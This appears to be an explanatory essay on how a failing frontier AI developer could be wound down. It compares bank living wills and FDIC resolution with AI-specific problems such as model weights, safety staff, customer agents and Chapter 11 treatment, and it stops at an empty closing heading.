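# Resolution planning and safe wind-down of a failing frontier AI developer

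## What is resolution planning, and why might an AI developer need it?

Resolution planning means deciding, while a company is still healthy, how someone could close it, sell it or split it up if it failed. The practice comes from banking, where supervisors require large banks to keep such plans, known as living wills, so that one bank's failure does not spread to its depositors and to other banks. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, may need similar plans. Two of them, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), have no older business to fall back on, and they spend very large sums before earning the revenue they hope will cover them. If either failed, somebody would have to decide what happened to its models, the people and systems that guard them, and the customers whose work depends on them.

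### Insolvency, resolution and wind-down

A company is insolvent when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due, or when it owes more than it owns. It can meet either condition without the other. A developer might own chips worth more than all its debts but lack the cash for its next payroll. Another might have enough cash for a year but owe its lenders more than its assets would sell for. Bankruptcy is the court procedure that often follows insolvency.

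Resolution puts a public authority in charge instead. The authority keeps a failed firm's critical functions going and makes its owners and creditors bear the losses. Critical functions are services whose sudden loss would harm people or institutions outside the firm, such as a bank's payment system. The authority may appoint a receiver, a person or body that takes control of the firm and its property. It may also move some services into a bridge entity, a temporary company that runs them until a buyer appears or an end date arrives. It is harder to say whether any AI service is a critical function, and the answer may change as more organisations hand work to AI.

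A resolution plan, or living will, sets all this out in advance. The term "living will" comes from medicine, where patients write down their wishes while they can still express them. "Wind-down" is a broader term for the planned closing of a business, whether or not it is insolvent. If the firm can still pay everyone it owes, the wind-down is called a solvent exit.

A developer needs time, money and authority to close in an orderly way, and a sudden collapse can leave it without them. Suppose a developer decides in January to close by September. It warns its customers and helps them move. It pays its security and monitoring staff a bonus to stay until the last model goes offline, counts the copies of every model, and then deletes them or hands them to someone fit to hold them. Now suppose the same developer runs out of money without a plan. Engineers leave because nobody can promise them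 wages. The unpaid server provider cuts off access, and customers' work stops halfway through. Or, arguably worse, managers keep the models running for the revenue and save money by cutting back on monitoring. Meanwhile, creditors ask what they can sell.

### What a frontier developer would leave behind

A failed frontier AI developer leaves behind code, contracts and customer data, as any software company does, but it also leaves model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in under half an hour. Ordinary source code is just as easy to copy, but the theft of a payroll program is mostly a commercial loss to its owner. A frontier model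 can help its holder break into computer systems, and nothing in practice forces the holder to restrict its use. A court cannot undo the copying of weights as it could the sale of a factory.

Some of those weights belong to models that the public has never used. Developers train and test a model for months before releasing it, and may hold it back longer if they judge it too dangerous or too expensive to offer. So a failing company's strongest model may well be one that outsiders know little about. A receiver would have to value it and decide how closely to guard it, with help from a few employees who might soon leave.

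A deployed model also needs safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour, including filters, monitoring, access controls and staff. Training can make a model decline dangerous requests, and that tendency stays with the weights when they are transferred, but whoever holds the weights can train it away. The other safeguards are separate from the weights, and somebody must keep paying for the computers that run them and the on-call staff who investigate what the filters catch. Because these safeguards bring in little revenue, a developer short of cash could cut them and keep selling the model, at least for a while.

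The staff are probably the weakest point. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, observed that most of what AI startups own is either intangible, such as algorithms and branding, or knowledge in their employees' heads. California, where many of those employees work, does not enforce noncompete clauses. Trout's example of how quickly that can matter is from November 2023, when more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to quit after the board tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. A team that monitors a model for misuse could leave just as quickly.

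Customers are the last part of the estate. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 2026) reports more than nine million paying business users and 1.6 million weekly users of Codex, the company's programming tool, and mentions governments among those building services on its platform. Many customers now run agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves with access to files, accounts and other software. Losing agents that answer customers and process invoices is closer to losing a department than to losing a word processor, whose documents can be opened in another program. A rival's model, even a better one, may not behave the same way in the same job. Several developers sell comparable models, which reduces the harm, but not every customer could switch overnight.

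### Three routes to failure

Insolvency is the familiar way for a company to fail, and Character.AI, a chatbot developer, went bankrupt in 2026. A frontier developer might take in $4 billion a quarter, owe $6 billion a quarter for computing, and sell new shares each year to cover the gap. If its latest model disappointed in the spring and investors decided to wait, it could be unable to pay for its data centres by June. It would then file for bankruptcy while its models were still serving customers.

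A distressed sale can come well before that point. Trout argued that a startup which fails to grow as promised may lose its backers, and that it then probably faces either shutdown or a forced sale to owners willing to pursue growth more aggressively. For example, a developer might have eight months of cash and one serious bidder, who wants the weights and two hundred researchers but not the team that tests models for dangerous abilities, and who gives the board ten days to answer. If the board accepts, every creditor gets paid and no bankruptcy judge reviews the deal, so a banker would see no failure, but the safeguards lose the people who ran them. The pressure starts even earlier because, according to Trout, managers who fear being overtaken have less reason to spend money on guarding against rare disasters.

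A developer can lose permission to operate while it still has plenty of money. Suppose a developer has two years' worth of cash when one of its models causes a serious incident, and a government orders it to stop offering that model. It can still pay its staff and landlords, but it can no longer serve the hospitals and software firms whose agents ran on the model. If most of its revenue came from those customers, it may become insolvent some quarters later. Writers on AI policy sometimes describe this case as a "licensed developer" losing its licence, but that phrase refers to proposals, since no US law yet licenses frontier AI developers. A government can still restrict a model without a licensing law, as the US government did with Anthropic's models in 2026.

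### Revenue, losses and promises

The largest independent developers are now big enough, and committed to enough future spending, for these to be practical questions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported from the company's share-sale prospectus that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year before. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter, and mainly blamed computing power bought on expensive short-term contracts. It has also committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, most of it on computing and infrastructure, which is roughly thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

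OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks. Press accounts compiled in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) put its third-quarter revenue at $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion. Adjusted figures leave out certain costs, often including pay in shares, so this loss is not directly comparable with Anthropic's $567 million. The $13.5 billion operating loss given for the same quarter in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) may be a closer match. On the adjusted measure, Anthropic made a profit of about $2.5 billion, a margin of 15%. The companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes the sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

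A presentation that OpenAI prepared in July projected that it would spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Its signed contracts come to less than this plan. Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler estimated that the agreements OpenAI has disclosed would cost $614 billion by 2030 if everyone carried them out on schedule (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). The bills fall due as data centres open, so delays and cancellations would postpone or reduce them. Anthropic's commitments also stretch over years, with about $70 billion due in the next twelve months, according to *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026).

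A company fails when it cannot pay what it owes, so losses alone do not mean that failure is near. Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge. The company had issued notes that investors can convert into shares, and accounting rules treat a rise in the notes' value as a cost even though no cash changes hands. Both Anthropic and OpenAI can keep paying for some time. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its share sale in November then raised roughly $79.4 billion, and seven partners promised another $26 billion, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to a single unnamed source quoted by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing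 debut*, and expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year. At that pace the money would last almost three years.

But both companies plan to expand. The $70 billion that Anthropic owes over the coming year is about equal to a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate, before it pays any employees. OpenAI's July projection showed revenue growing from roughly $36 billion this year to $350 billion in 2030, but still showed the company spending $278 billion more cash than it took in over that period. Subtracting this year's $45 billion leaves some $233 billion, which is over $100 billion more than the company reportedly has. Investors or lenders would have to supply the difference. They may well do so, but Forlini also reported that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round after lowering both the amount and the target valuation, and that its annualised revenue had stayed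 at around $50 billion for two months, about a fifth below its own expectations. These figures suggest that the companies' solvency depends on growth and on investors' confidence, which can disappear quickly, though they don't amount to a forecast of bankruptcy.

### Could one large claim bankrupt a developer?

A single court judgment could also make a developer insolvent. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, asked whether frontier developers could survive a liability of about $20 billion. The figure is based on the limits of the insurance market, not on the damage an AI system might do. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, run to a few billion dollars, and a company that combined several might reach $20 billion at the very most. Existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts and the failure of critical infrastructure, so a developer that caused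 a catastrophe of that kind would have to pay largely from its own funds.

Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could absorb a $20 billion claim. For the startups, it was "very plausible" that a claim of that size would mean bankruptcy, with victims receiving only part of what a court had awarded them. Anthropic was a possible exception because it might be able to raise more money. OpenAI's fate would depend on whether its investors put in new capital or tried to sell their stakes, and a rush to sell could itself force the company into bankruptcy. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, looked safer because of Musk's fortune and the company's supercomputer.

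The valuations in that analysis are now badly out of date. Trout valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, OpenAI at $300 billion and xAI at $80 billion in 2025. By the following spring, Anthropic had raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and OpenAI at $852 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In November 2026, Anthropic went public at $1.5 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly raising money at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026). Musk's SpaceX, which Oreskovic counts among the makers of frontier models, had listed in June at $1.77 trillion. A $20 billion claim would have equalled a third of Anthropic's value in 2025 but now equals a little over 1%.

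Valuation is a poor guide to what a company can pay, though, because the news that brought the claim would also lower the share price. Cash is a better guide, and for now it leads to the same conclusion. Twenty billion dollars is about a seventh of the liquidity Anthropic had in September and less than a sixth of what OpenAI reportedly holds, so neither company should go bankrupt over the claim today unless it also scared off the investors their spending plans rely on.

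A smaller developer might still fail. Trout valued Mistral, a French developer, at about $6 billion in 2025, and a company of that size could not pay $20 billion. Harm could also exceed the insurers' limit, and a bad enough disaster could produce claims that would ruin even Anthropic or OpenAI. A developer failing this way would be running out of money to pay its safety staff just when governments and customers needed them to find out what the model had done and whether it could happen again.

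## How do bank living wills work, and how far does the comparison with AI hold?

US authorities have prepared more thoroughly for the failure of banks than of most other companies, because ordinary bankruptcy served bank customers so badly. *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang, 2026, Iowa Law Review) recounts that before Congress created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in 1933, winding up a failed bank took about six years, and depositors then got back only a fraction of their money. Depositors who knew this had good reason to withdraw everything at the first rumour of trouble, and enough withdrawals can ruin a sound bank. The FDIC now insures deposits up to $250,000 per customer at each bank and takes charge of banks that fail, and it has dealt with more than 3,500 failures.

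The financial crisis of 2008 exposed a gap in this system. In a large banking group, a holding company usually owns an insured bank along with brokers and other businesses. The FDIC could take over only the insured bank, and some of the troubled firms, such as Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG, were not banks. Lehman filed for bankruptcy, which spread the panic, and the government rescued AIG with public money. In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act to give officials other choices.

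### Planning for an ordinary bankruptcy

Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act requires the largest financial groups to write a living will that would work in an ordinary bankruptcy court. Each group identifies its critical operations, meaning those whose interruption could threaten the country's financial stability, and the business lines that earn much of its profit. It lists which of its companies run them, what each company owns and owes, who has guaranteed whose debts, and which outside firms the group deals with most. It then describes how it would sell or close each part if the group failed. In 2018, Congress raised the asset threshold for the requirement from $50 billion to $250 billion.

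The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, reviews each plan jointly with the FDIC. If the two agencies agree that a plan is "not credible" or would not make an orderly resolution possible, the banking group usually gets ninety days to fix it. If it fails, the agencies can make it hold more capital (shareholders' money, which absorbs losses first) or cash, or stop it from growing. After two years without an acceptable plan, they can order it to sell businesses.

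The agencies have used some of these powers. In April 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the eight largest US banks: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. All but Wells Fargo had fixed their plans by December. The agencies then barred Wells Fargo from setting up new international banking entities or buying non-bank companies, and lifted the ban in April 2017 after the bank revised its plan again.

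Recent reviews have gone more smoothly. In May 2026 the agencies found no shortcomings in the plans of the eight largest US banks and 56 foreign ones (Federal Reserve, *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for certain domestic and foreign banking*, 2026). They also decided that four of the US banks had corrected weaknesses in how their 2023 plans dealt with derivatives (regreport.info, *Fed, FDIC say no shortcomings found in biggest banks' 2025 resolution plans*, 2026). In September they reviewed another 15 plans and doubted whether American Express's was feasible, but issued no formal finding of deficiency (Sanneh, *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will*, 2026).

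In the first three years, banks each spent between $500,000 and $105 million a year writing their plans, according to Government Accountability Office figures that Zhang cited. The most staff time any bank used was about a million hours. The highest of those sums is less than a day's revenue for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate.

### From Friday to Monday

When an insured bank fails, its state or federal regulator closes it, usually on a Friday, and appoints the FDIC as receiver. The bank does not go through bankruptcy court. In about 71% of failures since 1933, the FDIC has found another bank to take over the deposits and buy at least some of the assets. In those cases, customers have accounts at the new bank by Monday.

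If a bank is too large or complicated to sell in two days, the FDIC can set up a bridge bank and move the deposits, loans and contracts into it over the weekend. Depositors can still access their money on Monday, and borrowers keep repaying their loans. Shareholders and many creditors keep their claims on the old bank and share whatever the receiver recovers.

The FDIC needs good information to do this quickly, so it has a living-will rule for large insured banks, separate from section 165(d). Under the version it adopted in 2024, banks with at least $100 billion in assets file full plans and those with $50 billion to $100 billion file shorter ones.

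The law normally makes the FDIC choose whichever option costs its insurance fund least, so customers with more than $250,000 in their accounts can lose money. A "systemic risk exception" lets the FDIC protect these customers if a bank's failure threatens the whole financial system. Two thirds of the FDIC's board and two thirds of the Federal Reserve's board have to recommend the exception, and the Treasury secretary has to approve it after consulting the president.

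### Taking over the parent company

Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, the "orderly liquidation authority", lets the FDIC act as receiver for the parent company of a financial group. Officials have never used this power, and may do so only when ordinary bankruptcy would seriously harm financial stability and no private solution is available. The same two boards and the Treasury secretary must agree, an arrangement that lawyers call the "three keys". The FDIC can then borrow from a special fund to keep the group running.

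The FDIC's preferred method under Title II is "single point of entry", in which the agency would take over only the holding company and transfer its subsidiaries to a bridge company, so that the bank, the brokers and the foreign offices could stay open. This works only if the holding company has borrowed enough from investors who can afford to lose money. Suppose a group has $500 billion in assets. Its subsidiaries owe $400 billion to depositors and others, its holding company owes $60 billion to bondholders, and the remaining $40 billion belongs to shareholders. The group then loses $55 billion. The shareholders lose everything, and the subsidiaries are worth $45 billion after paying what they owe. The bondholders get that $45 billion in place of their $60 billion, probably as shares in a new company, and the depositors lose nothing.

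Since 2019 the Federal Reserve has required the eight largest US banking groups to keep a minimum amount of this loss-absorbing debt. In October 2022 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC asked for comments on whether some other large groups should keep similar debt inside the insured bank, so that the FDIC could protect uninsured depositors without a hurried sale, according to regalert.today's *Resolution-Related Resource Requirements for Large Banking Organizations* (2022).

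### March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) lent to technology companies and held their cash. More than 90% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, and over 40% of its assets were securities, such as long-dated government bonds, that had lost value as interest rates rose. On Wednesday, March 8, 2023, it announced that it needed to raise money to cover billions of dollars in losses. Depositors rushed to withdraw, and on Friday California's regulator closed the bank.

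SVB filed its first living will only the year before it failed. Its assets had passed $100 billion in 2021, which brought it under the FDIC's rule for insured banks. The plan it filed under that rule gave the FDIC several options, including selling the bank whole or in parts. SVB had no section 165(d) plan because its assets, about $200 billion, were below the $250 billion threshold.

On Sunday evening, officials invoked the systemic risk exception and promised to protect every deposit at SVB and at Signature Bank, which had also failed. The Federal Reserve opened an emergency lending programme for other banks the same day. The FDIC moved SVB's deposits to a bridge bank, and two weeks later First Citizens, a much smaller bank from North Carolina, agreed to take over the deposits and loans. The failure cost the insurance fund around $20 billion, compared with $1 billion or less in a typical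 year.

Zhang wrote that nobody seemed to bother with living wills during the panic. The final sale resembled one of the options in SVB's plan, but whole-bank sales are the FDIC's usual method, so it would probably have tried one even without the plan. Depositors calmed down because of the guarantee, which no bank can write into its own plan.

The panic soon reached Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank that had gone through a decade of losses and scandals. A year earlier, the Swiss financial regulator had approved the bank's emergency plans, which used single point of entry, and described them as "effective and ready to implement". Instead of using these plans, the Swiss authorities arranged on March 19 for UBS, the country's other giant bank, to take over Credit Suisse. The central bank lent $108 billion, the government agreed to cover as much as $10 billion of UBS's losses, and the regulator wiped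 out $17 billion of Credit Suisse's bonds. Officials had not tried either bank's plan, so the plans themselves had not failed.

### Too scared to use

Zhang, a law professor at the University of Michigan, gave two explanations. One is that these tools deal with a single firm, while a panic involves the whole system. A living will for one bank does little to reassure depositors at another. In 1933, 2008 and 2023, panic eased when the government backed all banks or whole markets, through deposit insurance or emergency lending open to many firms.

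The other explanation is that officials are afraid, so they choose a bailout, which they have seen work, over a procedure that no one has tried. In the first days of a crisis, they cannot tell whether a problem is peculiar to one bank or shared by all of them. SVB's mix of uninsured deposits and bonds that had lost value was extreme, but rising interest rates had hurt every bank that held government bonds. Investors and depositors demand a rescue, and a mistake could put millions of people out of work.

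The Swiss case is the better evidence for this. According to Zhang, the trouble was confined to Credit Suisse, which was exactly the kind of failure the officials' plan was designed for. The Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators, later concluded that the Swiss could have carried out the plan. Swiss officials had worried about how markets would react when shareholders and bondholders lost money, whether customers would trust a rebuilt bank, and whether the legal steps would work.

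SVB is weaker evidence because Section 165(d) did not cover it. Title II excludes insured banks, so it would have reached only SVB's parent company. The FDIC already had the power to put the bank into a bridge bank, and did so. The number of approvals doesn't explain the choice of a guarantee over Title II either, since both needed the same three. The guarantee protected uninsured depositors, who would otherwise have taken a loss while other banks' customers watched. That fits Zhang's account of fear, though it's less clear that a plan that went unused would have worked better.

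Supporters of living wills say that writing one is useful even if it is never used, because a bank that has to describe its structure may simplify that structure. Zhang accepted that the effect exists but considered it tiny. Producing a tenth plan costs much less than producing the first, and after 2023 bankers may doubt that anyone will follow the plans.

Zhang proposes giving regulators practice. Congress could lower the threshold from $250 billion to between $10 billion and $50 billion, so that regulators could try out the system on failures that mattered but would not endanger the economy. A $25 billion threshold would cover at least 85 groups. Experience helped the Federal Reserve, which needed nine months to open six emergency lending programmes in the 2008 crisis but, with those as models, opened thirteen in two months in 2020.

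### The FDIC's 2026 proposal

Travis Hill, now the FDIC's chairman, drew a different lesson from the 2023 bank failures. In his dissent from the 2024 rule, *Statement by Vice Chairman Travis Hill on the Final Rule* (Hill, 2024), he accepted that the failures offered a few lessons, such as the need to quickly set up a virtual data room (an online store of documents that lets bidders examine a failed bank). But he argued that the new rule went far beyond those lessons. Hill has also said that the FDIC and the buyers decide how to sell a failed bank, so a bank's own predictions are of little use. Zhang wants officials to practise carrying out plans, whereas Hill wants them to have better data and shorter plans.

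In June 2026 the FDIC proposed to rewrite its rule for insured banks along Hill's lines. The asset threshold for filing a plan would rise from $50 billion to $100 billion, cutting the number of banks that must file from 48 to 32, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026). The proposal would remove more than half of the required contents, including the imagined failure, the strategy for dealing with it and the estimate of what the bank would be worth. The FDIC would stop judging whether a plan is credible and would check only that it meets the requirements.

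The FDIC would keep requiring practical details from banks and add some new ones. Banks would have to map their computer systems, name the key staff who also work for an affiliate, and give the time each day when they stop processing deposits and loans. The FDIC would then use this information to write its own strategy, an approach closer to the European Union's, where the authorities write the plans.

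The ABA Banking Journal reported that the FDIC's board voted unanimously to issue the proposal. The FDIC took comments until August 31, 2026, and seems not to have adopted a final rule by mid-October. The 2024 rule stands until it does, but the FDIC has already excused all the banks that rule currently covers from filing in 2027. The proposal doesn't change section 165(d), though Hill said in *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters* that he also expected to discuss changes to that process with the Federal Reserve.

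### Could an AI developer suffer a run?

A bank promises to repay depositors on demand but lends much of their money for years at a time. It can't repay everyone at once, so anyone who expects others to withdraw has a reason to withdraw first. An AI developer owes its customers a service, but no money apart from prepaid credit. If a tenth of them left this month, it would lose about a tenth of its revenue, and with reserves as large as OpenAI reportedly has, it could keep paying its bills for a long time. So customers are unlikely to start a run like SVB's, which took three days.

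Investors, suppliers and staff could still behave somewhat like depositors. A fund that expects other funds to refuse to buy shares in the next sale will refuse as well, and a data-centre owner who hears about it may ask for payment in advance. An engineer who expects the team to break up has a reason to take the first good job offer. Governments can stop a deposit run by promising to repay depositors, because depositors want a known sum and the state can always pay it. A promise of six months' wages might keep some of the people who monitor a model, but many of them will have hoped to get rich from shares that are now worthless.

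### Would the failure spread?

Banks lend to one another and own similar assets, so the failure of one can weaken the rest within days. A frontier AI developer mostly owes money to cloud companies, chip makers and data-centre builders rather than to other developers. A supplier that expanded to meet a developer's orders could be left with empty buildings and loans to repay if the developer failed. The failure could also interrupt the work of the developer's customers, who might then be unable to serve their own customers.

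The more worrying link is probably investors' confidence. If a developer fails because its latest model was poor, its rivals will have money to buy what is left, but if investors give up on the whole industry, the rivals will be short of cash too and a plan that relies on selling to one of them will not work. SVB had a buyer partly because First Citizens was healthy. Zhang's distinction between one firm's trouble and the system's therefore also matters for AI.

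### Substitutes and timing

Deposits are easy to replace because a dollar is worth the same at any bank. Small-business loans are harder to replace because a local loan officer knows things about the borrower that are not in the file. AI services are more like these loans. A company may have spent a year adjusting its instructions and checks to one model's behaviour, and would have to test them all again with another model. A large developer's customers would also need computing power from their new provider. A rival whose data centres were already full could not take them on over a weekend unless it also took over the failed developer's machines.

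Banks also stop work at the end of the day, which gives the FDIC a safe moment to act. In June 1974 German regulators closed Herstatt Bank, the country's thirty-fifth largest, in the middle of a working day. It had already received currency from banks abroad but had not yet paid for it in New York. Banks around the world began holding back payments to one another. AI agents work through the night and the weekend. Switching off a model at 6 p.m. on a Friday might stop one agent halfway through moving a hospital's records and another after it had ordered goods but before it had paid for them. The FDIC's request for daily cut-off times would be useful here too, but a developer would have to work out where an agent could safely stop in each kind of job.

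### An asset that can be copied

When the FDIC moves a loan to a bridge bank, the old bank no longer has it, but moving model weights makes another copy, and the old one remains until someone deletes it. An AI developer's receiver would have to find every copy, including backups and those on rented servers, and would still have to trust that no employee had kept one. Selling the weights raises a similar problem. Bidders for a bank can read its loan files in a virtual data room without gaining the right to collect the loans, but a bidder who downloads the weights has the product and no longer needs to buy it. The receiver could keep the weights on its own computers and let bidders test the model remotely, though bidders would then learn less about what they were buying.

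A model can be copied, unlike a bank's cash, and this also has an advantage. A healthy developer could leave a spare copy with a trusted custodian, who could start running the model if the developer later failed.

Loss-absorbing debt would be less useful to an AI developer than to a bank. In the earlier example, the bank could support itself again once its bondholders had taken the loss. A developer that turned all its debt into shares would save the interest, but if it spent more on computing than it earned, it would still need new money the next month. Bank resolution also assumes that the harm is mostly financial, so that someone can pay for it, but bondholders could not absorb the loss if a thief copied the developer's model weights during the weekend.

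### Are AI developers too big to fail?

A company is "too big to fail" when people expect the government to rescue it because its collapse would do too much damage. This expectation lowers the company's borrowing costs, because lenders think taxpayers will repay them, and encourages it to take more risk. In an interview with the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop". Sam Altman backed away from the idea, and David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, said there would be no bailout.

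Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, written when investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion, gives arguments for and against the company being too big to fail. AI companies have driven much of the rise in the stock market, and presidents fear a crash. OpenAI has made deals with chip makers, other large American companies and foreign governments, all of which would have reasons to lobby for its survival. The United States also wants its companies to lead in AI. Sacks could argue that the country needs AI but not OpenAI in particular, but Leicht found it hard to see how the rest of the industry could survive OpenAI's failure.

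Leicht still doubted that a bailout was likely. The US government rescued the carmakers in 2008 and 2009 because they employed many people in a politically important state, and Lockheed in 1971 because the armed forces needed it. OpenAI employs few people, mostly in California. If it collapsed because the expected revenue never arrived, voters would wonder whether AI was as important as its makers had claimed. A rescue would also be unpopular because AI is unpopular.

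Leicht also argued that investors could absorb the loss. Much of the money in the AI boom consisted of promises to pay for unbuilt data centres and unshipped chips. If OpenAI failed, it would not keep those promises, and other companies could use its existing data centres and hire its staff. A car factory is expensive to convert to another use, but a chip that ran one company's model can run another's. Large institutional investors would lose a lot of money, but the economy would lose few real assets.

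This argument is convincing for shareholders, who can lose their whole investment without missing a payment to anyone. It is less certain for lenders and suppliers, because it depends on how much they have borrowed themselves. It also gets weaker as the promises turn into buildings financed with loans. OpenAI's reported valuation has more than doubled since Leicht wrote, and Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so a collapse would also affect ordinary people's savings.

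Earlier refusals are a poor guide to what a government will do in a panic. The senators who wrote the Dodd-Frank Act promised that taxpayers would never again have to rescue a giant Wall Street firm. SVB was only the eighteenth-largest US banking group, yet officials protected all its depositors. Sacks was among those who publicly demanded this on the day the bank closed. Protecting a bank's customers is different from rescuing its owners, but the customers of a failed AI developer could demand the same protection if their hospitals and payrolls depended on its agents.

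Zhang's advice to practise on smaller failures would be hard to follow in AI, because there are only a few frontier developers and the first to collapse could be among the largest companies in the world. Zhang saw no hope of following it in Switzerland, where UBS is now the only large bank left.

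## What happens to a bankrupt AI company's models today?

A failing AI developer in the US would go to an ordinary bankruptcy court, where its model weights would be property to sell for its creditors' benefit. No US agency can close the developer and reopen it over a weekend, as the FDIC does with banks. Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and is selling its models along with other assets.

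Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021 (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). By October it had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on the app. At least seven families had sued over suicides or other harm that they blamed on its chatbots. The lawsuits hastened the company's decline, according to Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026). It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

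### Filing for bankruptcy

A company starts a Chapter 11 case by filing a petition with a federal bankruptcy court, and it does not have to be insolvent. Its managers usually stay in charge, but they must look after the company's property for its creditors. They need the court's permission for anything outside ordinary business, such as selling a division or borrowing against the company's assets. Character.AI filed in Delaware on October 12 and announced in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it wanted to sell or license all or nearly all of its assets.

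The bankruptcy petition triggers an automatic stay, which immediately stops most creditors from collecting debts, seizing property or continuing lawsuits. A data-centre owner with three months of unpaid bills could not cut off a bankrupt developer to force payment, and usually could not cancel the contract just because of the bankruptcy. The developer would still have to pay for the computing it used after filing. The stay does not prevent governments from enforcing safety laws or employees from resigning.

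A company that was short of cash before it filed often needs a new loan to get through the case. The court can let the new lender collect ahead of older creditors, and the lender may set a deadline for finding a buyer. If the money runs out first, the judge can convert the case to a Chapter 7 liquidation, in which a trustee, often a lawyer or an accountant, takes charge of what is left. The trustee would then have custody of the weights, at least for a while.

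### Weights as property

Under section 541 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a bankruptcy filing creates an "estate" that includes almost everything the company owns, wherever it is. The section does not mention model weights, but it is broad enough to include them. Character.AI's list of assets for sale included "all AI models and weights", along with its website, brand, nine patents, users' chats and the accounts through which it earned advertising revenue (Rijo, *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs*, 2026).

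It is less clear what kind of property weights are. US copyright protects the work of human authors, and a computer sets the weights during training, so copyright may not apply. A patent can cover a way of training a model, but not the resulting weights. Trade secret law fits best. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer loses this protection if it publishes its weights, and may lose it if it guards them carelessly.

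Creditors have good reason to want the weights kept secure until the sale, since a leak could destroy most of their value. They have less reason to pay for the monitoring that stops customers from misusing the model. Suppose monitoring costs $4 million a month and the sale is three months away. Ending the monitoring would leave creditors another $12 million to share, and the buyer might not pay any less for the model. This carries some risk for creditors, because the Supreme Court held in *Reading v. Brown* (1968) that people whom a business negligently harms during its bankruptcy collect ahead of its ordinary creditors. But lenders who expect their involvement to end within months may well accept that risk.

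### Weights as collateral

A developer can also pledge its weights to a lender. State commercial law treats trade secrets and software as "general intangibles", and a lender usually secures its claim to them by filing a short public notice in the state where the borrower is incorporated. Many lenders take a claim over everything the borrower owns, which would include the weights even if neither party had considered them. If the borrower defaults outside bankruptcy, the lender can take the collateral and sell it in any commercially reasonable way. A lender that took a frontier model would need to store the weights securely.

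The automatic stay prevents a secured lender from seizing the weights during bankruptcy, but the lender still has first claim on the sale price. It can usually also make a "credit bid", offering the debt in place of cash. For example, a fund with a $3 billion loan secured on the weights could bid up to $3 billion without paying any cash. If nobody bid more, the fund would own the model, even if it had no engineers.

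A lender's claim from before the bankruptcy filing generally doesn't cover models the developer trains afterward, unless they count as "proceeds" of the original collateral. Developers often build a new version by training an old one further, so lawyers could argue for a long time over which models the claim covers.

### Contracts and customers

Section 365 lets a bankrupt company choose which of its unfinished contracts to keep. To keep one, it must pay what it owes under the contract and show that it can meet its future obligations. It can also transfer most contracts to a buyer, even those that forbid transfer, though many patent and copyright licences need the owner's consent. If it rejects a contract, the other side gets an unsecured claim for damages, which is often paid only in part.

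This would greatly help companies that have promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. A developer could keep the data centres it needed and reject a ten-year lease on the rest, leaving the landlord with a claim for damages. It could also reject contracts with its customers. If a buyer did not want to serve a hospital whose agents ran on the model, the hospital would have a claim for money, but nobody would have to keep its agents running.

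Section 365(n) gives stronger rights to customers who hold a licence to the technology itself. Congress added it in 1988, after an appeals court allowed a bankrupt company to end another firm's right to use its metal-coating process. A licensee can keep using patents, copyrights and trade secrets for as long as the licence runs if it keeps paying royalties, but it cannot make the bankrupt company supply updates or support.

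Most businesses that use a frontier model have no licence of this kind. They buy a service, sending requests to computers that the developer or a cloud company runs, so section 365(n) probably would not help them. A cloud company with a licence to run the model in its own data centres could probably keep its copy and go on serving customers, but without the developer's safety staff. It would also have to follow the sale closely, because courts have disagreed about whether a buyer can acquire technology free of a licensee's rights.

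### The auction and whom it serves

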